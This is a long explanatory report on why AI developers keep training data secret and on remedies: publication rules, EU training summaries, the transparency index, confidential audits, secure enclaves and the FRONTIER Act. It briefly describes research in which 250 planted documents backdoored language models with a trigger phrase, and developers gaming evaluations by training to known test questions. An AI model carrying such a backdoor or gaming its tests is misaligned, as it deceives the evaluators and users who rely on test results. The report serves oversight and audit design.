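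Contracts explain some of the remaining secrecy. A publisher that licenses its archive may want to keep the price confidential, and so may the developer, because the next publisher would ask for at least as much. A developer that pays extra for exclusive rights to practice tasks would lose that exclusivity by publishing them. But developers help write these contracts, and could ask for the right to name their suppliers or show the terms to a regulator. A confidentiality clause may therefore result from a developer's preference for secrecy as much as it causes the secrecy.

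### Copyright

Critics suspect that developers also keep training data secret to avoid being sued, though the companies do not give this reason. A developer that lists the books in its training data gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. The Verge raised this possibility when GPT-4 came out. Its reporter asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could say definitively that its data contained no pirated material, and he did not reply.

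In the United States, a court can usually award the owner of a registered copyright at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that had infringed the copyright in 100,000 books would therefore face damages of between $75 million and $15 billion.

Developers answer that training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, quotes the company's prospectus. Anthropic told investors that courts had not yet "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training. It said it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful but warned that it might be liable.

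This answer defends the training but does not explain the secrecy. Even a company with a sound defence would prefer fewer lawsuits, because each one is expensive to fight. The timing is inconclusive. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's data in March 2023, about three months before authors began to sue it over their books, but programmers had already sued it over their code in 2022. Legal risk probably contributed to the secrecy, though we can't tell how much. The motive matters less now that courts can order developers to show their data to the people suing them.

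### How developers keep their secrets

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced stricter reviews before publishing research and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design that almost all language models are based on, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing that work today.

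Business Insider reported in the same month that some of DeepMind's British staff had non-compete clauses, commonly for six months and sometimes for a year for senior researchers. They reportedly received their pay during this period, as staff do at many trading firms. Many American developers cannot do the same because they are based in California, which does not enforce non-compete clauses against employees. They have to rely on confidentiality agreements, high pay and the threat of a lawsuit.

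OpenAI restricts information within the company, as some trading firms do. According to a Financial Times report from July 2025, employees working on its o1 model, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. The company also kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection and used fingerprint scans to control who entered certain rooms. It tightened security further after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

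Some of OpenAI's employment terms covered more than technical secrets. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A ban on criticism can keep the public from hearing about a safety problem, though it does little to prevent a rival from copying a data mixture.

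Contractors who label data often know even less than employees do. Josh Dzieza reported in 2023, for New York magazine and The Verge, that companies warned these workers not to discuss their jobs even with friends, gave projects code names, and split the work so finely that many could not tell what they were helping to build or for whom. Workers who know so little can hardly judge whether they object to the product.

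The breach at Mercor showed the weak point of this system. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, the three-year-old company, valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that Mercor used. The attack put at risk training methods that The Next Web described as perhaps the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

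A developer can strictly control its own offices and still lose its secrets through a supplier. It is still uncertain what the hackers obtained from Mercor. A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed this, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects there as it investigated.

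The breach also exposed workers' information, including biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), and the plaintiffs accused the company of improper monitoring. Mercor had gathered a large amount of private information about people who often knew very little about the companies they were working for.

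### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund firm in Hangzhou that uses machine learning to trade Chinese shares. High-Flyer bought thousands of AI chips for its research, and in 2023 its co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek with the firm's backing. High-Flyer does not publish its trading signals, but DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models and explains in detail how it trained them.

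DeepSeek had less reason for secrecy than a trading firm does, because a model, unlike a trading signal, still works after others copy it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives a company only temporary protection, and that the lasting advantage lies in its staff and what they learn. DeepSeek also had more to gain from openness than OpenAI did, because it was little known abroad and free weights brought it users and attention.

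DeepSeek gives away its model weights and explains its methods, but it does not publish its training data. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, it gave the total as 14.8 trillion tokens and briefly described how it prepared the data, without listing the sources or their proportions. Copyright, privacy, the accusations of distillation and the value of the data recipe may all have contributed to this secrecy.

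Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over R1 without the training data. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek had created the model through a distillation attack, but when Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that the pretraining data for the underlying model came from ordinary web pages and electronic books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. An inspector with access to the data could count these answers and see whether they look like stray web pages or a deliberate collection.

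## The case for publishing

Researchers, authors, publishers and privacy campaigners all want AI developers to publish more about their training data, but a disclosure that serves one of them may be useless to another. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between describing the data and giving access to it. A description covers where the data came from, how much there was and how the developer cleaned it. Access may mean the whole dataset, a sample, or just a search tool that reports whether the dataset contains a particular document. Existing laws mostly require descriptions, but many of the purposes of disclosure require access.

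### What each purpose requires

A model may serve some groups badly because its training data contains little about them. Outsiders can discover the weakness by testing the model, but they need information about the data to find the cause. If a model writes poor Hungarian, for instance, the developer may have collected too little Hungarian text or filtered it out as low quality. To judge whether data represents a population, an auditor would need a large random sample or the full dataset. However, Shen and colleagues warn that balanced data does not guarantee a fair model. A model trained on unbalanced data can also be fair, because the developer can give extra weight to under-represented material during training.

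Disclosure would also help people judge whether a high benchmark score reflects memorization. Outsiders cannot reliably detect this from the model's answers, because a model can sometimes produce a passage word for word that was never in its training data. A tool for searching the training data would be enough to check for known questions. Testers can also write new questions and keep them secret, which requires nothing from the developer, but then everyone else has to trust the testers.

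Descriptions are least useful against poisoned data, material planted to change how a model behaves. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. A summary of trillions of tokens would not reveal 250 documents. A list of websites would let researchers check for sites they already knew to be compromised, but they would need the data itself to find unknown attacks. Publishing all of it would also show attackers which of their documents had passed the filters.

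Copyright holders have perhaps the most direct use for disclosure, because they can't easily sue over copying they can't prove. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of news articles, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court but does not bind it, considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It found the questions about the chatbot's answers relevant, but any publisher that challenges the training itself will have the same difficulty showing that its work was used.

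People disagree about how detailed the disclosure should be. A California bill, AB 412, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this practically impossible in an article republished by Techdirt as *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check training data against, and a software company can register its code without showing it to the public. The foundation also expects large companies to hire lawyers to deal with the requirement and some small developers to give up.

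These objections hold for a list of works but not for a list of websites, which a developer can compile from its own crawler's records. A search tool would also avoid the problem, because authors would supply their own texts and the developer would not need to know who owned what. The Allen Institute already offers a public tool, OlmoTrace, that matches its models' answers to passages in their training data. A commercial developer would have more to lose, because a rival could run thousands of searches to work out its sources. The developer would therefore have to limit each person's searches.

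Rights holders in the EU can opt out of commercial text and data mining, but they need information about crawlers and sources to check whether developers respected their choice. In the US, authors who learn through disclosure that a developer copied their books will still have no claim for the training if courts decide that it is fair use.

People worried about their privacy can learn from a description that a dataset contains personal information, which they could probably have guessed, but not whether it contains theirs. They would need to search the dataset to find out, and Shen and colleagues found no data transparency policy that requires developers to offer a search. An open search tool would let people look each other up, so a developer would have to verify who was asking.

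More generally, a company that chooses its own assessors can avoid its critics, but it can't stop them from reading a public document. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known survey of AI companies' disclosures, is an attempt to measure how much of this information companies provide. Stanford HAI's announcement of the index describes sharing it as "an essential public good".

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

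*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. A company earns a point if it has published enough information to satisfy the indicator, whether or not the disclosed practice is good.

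Seven companies wrote reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers then each scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and the average score rose by almost 10 points at this stage. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

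The table gives each company's total score, followed by its marks for three topics. "Obtaining data" covers sources such as crawling, licences and human labour. "Contents of data" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or replicate it. "Usage" covers how much people use the model, where and for what.

| Company | 2024 total | 2025 total | Obtaining data | Contents of data | Usage |
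|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 92% | 0% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
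| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024. Companies revealed least about the contents of their training data, where the average was 15% and eight of the 13 scored zero. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models but revealed little about the data used to train them.

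All 13 companies published which uses of their models they allow and forbid, but none gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. On average, the companies scored 29% for information about that model's users and effects. Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, so it is harder for business customers to know which version they are using.

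Companies also tend to publish what makes them look good. Twelve of the 13 published test results for their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results help to sell a model, while a list of its risks may encourage lawsuits. Even the ability results are hard to check, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

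A fixed set of questions makes this kind of selection easier to see, because a company gets no credit for questions it avoids. But companies can refuse to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports when asked fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy.

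Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM earned all 34 points for information about what went into its model and has stayed in business. IBM's example is weaker evidence about frontier developers. It sells mainly to other companies, which may want to know what a model was trained on before they rely on it. IBM also put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

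### Whether disclosure declined

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because the two scores cover different companies and use different standards. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for broadly describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

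The change in which companies were included mattered even more. The four newcomers pulled the overall average down, scoring an average of 21.5 points. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, some much lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer partly offset this. Mistral fell by 37 points, though some of that may reflect the change of method, because it wrote its own report in 2024 and left the job to the researchers in 2025.

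Individual cases are better evidence of a decline in transparency than the index, which can't measure how much more secretive several companies became. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

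### The European Union's training summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data for every general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. California has a similar law, AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court.

In the European Commission's template for training data summaries, developers identify the model and the types of data, describe each kind of source, and explain how they handle copyright opt-outs and illegal content. For crawled data, they list the top 10% of web domains by content taken, or fewer if the company is small. The scope of this rule confused some companies, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. Developers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the European market. If they train the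 model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after an important change, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains.

The template is a compromise, because the Act also requires the Commission to take account of trade secrets. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of each dataset, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges. Rights holders had already objected to a related document, the draft code of practice on how developers can comply with the Act. They said it offered "no meaningful assistance" to those trying to enforce their rights, according to Fortune (2025).

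The EU duty to publish a summary of training data took effect in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported finding no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned categories as broad as "AI-generated synthetic data".

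Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries, mostly from developers of open models. Four passed their assessment, including one for the Swiss model Apertus that earned top marks. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. If a small research team can write a good summary, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hardly claim that writing one is too expensive, though it can still argue that it has more to protect.

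Many more companies published summaries once the Commission could fine them. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers began. By December, it had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all published some. In August, the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs.

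The lab also lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but where it found none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The list is preliminary, and some companies may have a valid reason. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it built one from the other, a single summary might be enough. Writer's Palmyra X5 was on sale before August 2025, and models that old have until August 2027. But the list also includes newer models from Writer and IBM, the top two companies in the Stanford index, so even unusually open companies can, in the lab's view, fail to publish what the law requires.

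The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), by the lab's researchers, describes the method. Small developers of open models get the best grades, and the largest companies get middling or poor ones.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
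| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab explains why summaries with a fair amount of information can be of little use. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. Google covered whole families of models in a single document. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not tell it to stay away. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. No company named a data source that was the subject of a lawsuit.

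Shen and colleagues point out that a company may rationally prefer the penalty for poor disclosure to the lawsuits that full disclosure would bring. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. A disclosure law counters this incentive only if companies expect someone to check what they publish.

The history of American food labels suggests that such checks can easily lapse. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Training data is harder to check than food, because any laboratory can measure the vitamins in a carton of juice but nobody can reliably reconstruct a dataset from the model it produced. An inspector may therefore need to see the data to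 verify a summary of it.

The Commission does not itself check the data, but it can act on complaints or on warnings from a panel of independent experts (Mondaq, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*). Its AI Office has set up online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. On 24 August 2026, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

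In December, the AI Office was still investigating whether companies had complied with the rules on summaries. It can order a developer to correct a summary, which would help everyone who reads it. But developers answer the AI Office's questions privately, so an author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book may learn nothing from those answers.

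## The case for confidential inspection

Supporters of confidential inspection want AI developers to open their data, models and internal records to a competent, independent inspector, much as companies open their accounts to a financial auditor. The public would learn only the inspector's conclusion. This suits questions with short answers that depend on secret evidence, such as whether a developer tested a model before release, or whether customers are getting the model it tested. It does less for people who need the evidence itself, such as an author who wants to sue over the use of her book in training.

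Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. They argue that publication alone cannot create trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Some authors work for groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these groups could gain work from the plan.

### What auditors would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. Copyright is not on the list. For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

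Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve a public chatbot without knowing about a riskier model that only staff use. The company might loosen a safety filter after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out when other software splits the task into steps. A company might guard its public product well but leave the servers that store its models' weights exposed.

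Auditors would study how the company uses its computing hardware, because this can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody mentioned. They would also read release checklists and interview staff to find out whether they follow the written rules.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

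| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to training data | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus the model's written reasoning and output probabilities | The company's statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box | Parts of the data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | The training data | Several million dollars a year |
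| 4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The training data, with tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not a model the company hasn't disclosed. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, compare its policies with its records, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they are auditing is the one customers receive. They still assume the company is not deliberately deceiving them. Level 3 audits should catch most concealment, and level 4 audits should be reliable even against determined, well-funded cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 4 audits could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

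They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. Levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027. At the recommended levels, auditors would see some of the training data at most and would have to assume that the rest was similar. Even auditors who saw all of it could miss harmful data, because research published in 2026 found that such data can pass screening.

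Large developers can easily afford these audits. In 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $1 million every twelve minutes. Qualified auditors are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

The simplest way for a company to show auditors its secrets without giving them copies would be to have them work on its premises or on computers it monitors, under a confidentiality agreement. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", who may see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. A developer could also divide its secrets among several auditors so that no one person learns everything. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report,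 and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst.

Evaluators of AI models, like the models' owners, have information they want to keep secret. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide.

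Training data is one of the most contentious items. Developers have commercial, legal and ethical reasons to hide it, but evaluators may need it to interpret a test. For example, GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical drawings. This looks impressive unless the training data contained many similar drawings.

Evaluators mainly want to hide their test questions, because a developer that knows the questions can train for them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the cars' software detected official tests from details such as steering wheel position and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when evaluators are at work and it controls the system they are testing.

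Most evaluators send their questions through the developer's interface, where the developer can record them. Some developers offer not to keep these records, but it is unclear whether outsiders could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Hiding the test from developers has a drawback, because they know their own models best. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of this help by telling evaluators more about the model.

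### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. An enclave can run one party's secret test on another party's secret model.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks it the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score. Both sides read the program's code.
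2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the code, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature, so each knows that the agreed program is running.
3. The developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them.
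4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

Suppose the model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator learns the score without seeing the weights. The developer learns that the agreed test took place, and perhaps the score, but doesn't see the questions.

OpenMined, a non-profit group that makes privacy software, has tried this kind of inspection with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, using Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early demonstration could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture, a detail OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. An enclave cannot by itself show that customers use the same model, so the company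 would also have to prove that its servers run weights with the same fingerprint.

The same method could in principle search training data. An auditor could load a confidential list of 10,000 books, the developer could load its dataset, and the program could report how many of the books it found. The auditor would not see the rest of the data, and the developer would not see the list. Bucknall and colleagues note that such a search is a poor way to look for harmful content. An inspector has to browse the data to find that, which exposes far more of it.

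### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography may let a developer prove a fact about its model or data without showing either to anyone. The developer first gives the auditor a fingerprint of the model or dataset. This is called a commitment, because the developer can't later swap in a different version without changing the fingerprint. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a statement about the committed material is true, such as that the model achieved a certain score on a test. Anyone can check the certificate without learning anything else about the model.

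Brundage and colleagues like this approach because it could remove the need for a trusted inspector, but they say it must become much more efficient before it is practical at scale. The designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole test, so they protect only the developer's secrets.

A more basic difficulty is that a proof covers only the material the developer committed to. It can show that a dataset contains no copy of a certain book, but not that the developer trained on nothing else. To find undeclared training, auditors would have to account for the developer's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the declared projects used 70, the developer would have to explain the other 30, which could easily include a small undeclared training run.

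### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make some inspections compulsory. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The weapons, attacks and loss of control it covers have little to do with copyright or with what ordinary customers want to know.

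Under the bill, a developer that had earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could demand access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. To protect its trade secrets, the developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Developers would generally have to justify their redactions and send an unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill is less clear on whether this applies to audit reports, because another clause gives officials only a redacted copy.

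The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would continuously assess the company's safety measures, including those for models used only by staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Each report would have to describe any significant limits on the verifier's access. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

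Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's safety measures are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking accounts, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent AI verification, praised this combination of competition and accountability. The threat of losing a licence may work slowly, though, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could go unnoticed for years.

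OpenAI supports these inspections even though it would have to submit to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill may appeal to developers partly because it would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting. If the federal inspections turned out to be weak, states could not add stronger ones.

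In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it needs truly independent verification and records made as events happen. One such record would be a fingerprint of the training data, filed with the regulator before training began.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam had been pushing for a committee to take up the bill that month. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

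### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Critics of confidential inspection worry that a company will choose, pay and silence its own inspector. Outsiders can't see the evidence, so they have little chance of noticing when an inspector has been too lenient.

Financial auditing shows the danger of an auditor depending on the company it audits for income. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest audit could have cost Andersen both fees, and the firm was also checking arrangements that its own consultants had helped design. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but they concede that the existing board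 still finds careless audits and that auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

Inspectors employed by the company they inspect are in an even worse position. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees doing certification work for the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

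The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers and their yearly auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and would ban payment that depends on an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on such payment necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Accountants often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% limit, and there may not be that many. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would inspect.

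Insurers could pay auditors instead, since insurers lose money if an auditor misses a serious risk. A regulator could also pay them from a fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well these alternatives work and did not choose between them.

Payment matters less if the company can refuse the inspection. Most evaluations of AI are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can turn the evaluation down, and evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism. Some have had to fight for the right to publish their findings. A legal duty to accept inspection would strengthen the evaluators' position, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could force developers to expose their models to theft.

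### Inspectors as a source of leaks

Developers object that every inspector is another person who could leak their secrets or be hacked. American trading firms raised the same objection when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sought easier access to their source code. An auditor with several competing clients would be an especially attractive target for hackers, as Mercor was, and might unintentionally pass ideas from one client to another. If an auditor breaks a confidentiality agreement, the company can sue, but its rivals may still know what was leaked.

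Secure rooms and enclaves reduce this risk but make inspections less thorough. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to document a finding well enough for someone else to check it. An auditor who can run only an agreed program can't follow up a surprising result until both sides agree on a new one.

How much a leak would harm a company depends on what the inspector needs to see. An auditor checking whether the company followed its own release procedure needs test results and records of decisions, which would be of limited use to a rival. Checking for documents planted in the training data may require the data itself. A developer worried about leaking its data recipe has good reason to restrict how auditors handle the data, but much less reason to keep them away from its safety records.

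## Does describing the data give the secret away?

A company helps its rivals if it publishes its whole recipe, but not if it says only that it uses public data. Supporters of secrecy and of publication disagree about disclosures between those extremes. Finance has better measurements of the effect of disclosure than AI does, because researchers can compare the returns of a signal or a fund before and after outsiders learned about it.

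### Trading signals after publication

In 2016, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published the best-known of these measurements in the Journal of Finance. They took 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict the returns of American shares. For each, they built an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against those with the lowest. They compared each portfolio's returns in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

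McLean and Pontiff needed the middle period because a researcher who tries many variables will find some that worked by luck, and that luck will not last whether or not anybody reads the article. Compared with the original study, returns were on average 26% lower in the middle period, before publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attributed only the difference, 32 percentage points, to traders who had learned about the signal from the article.

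The split is approximate. Finance researchers circulate drafts for years, so some traders may have learned of a signal during the middle period, and publicity could then explain more than 32 points. But Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 signals in 39 countries for a 2020 article in the Journal of Financial Economics, and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. Signals elsewhere may have kept their value because trading was too expensive for rivals to act on them.

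These results provide little evidence about how much a vague description would give away. A journal article gives the exact formula and the evidence that it works, which is far more than any law requires of an AI developer. The study also covers signals that academics found and chose to publish, whereas trading firms' own signals may be weaker, faster or harder to copy.

### Funds that must list their holdings

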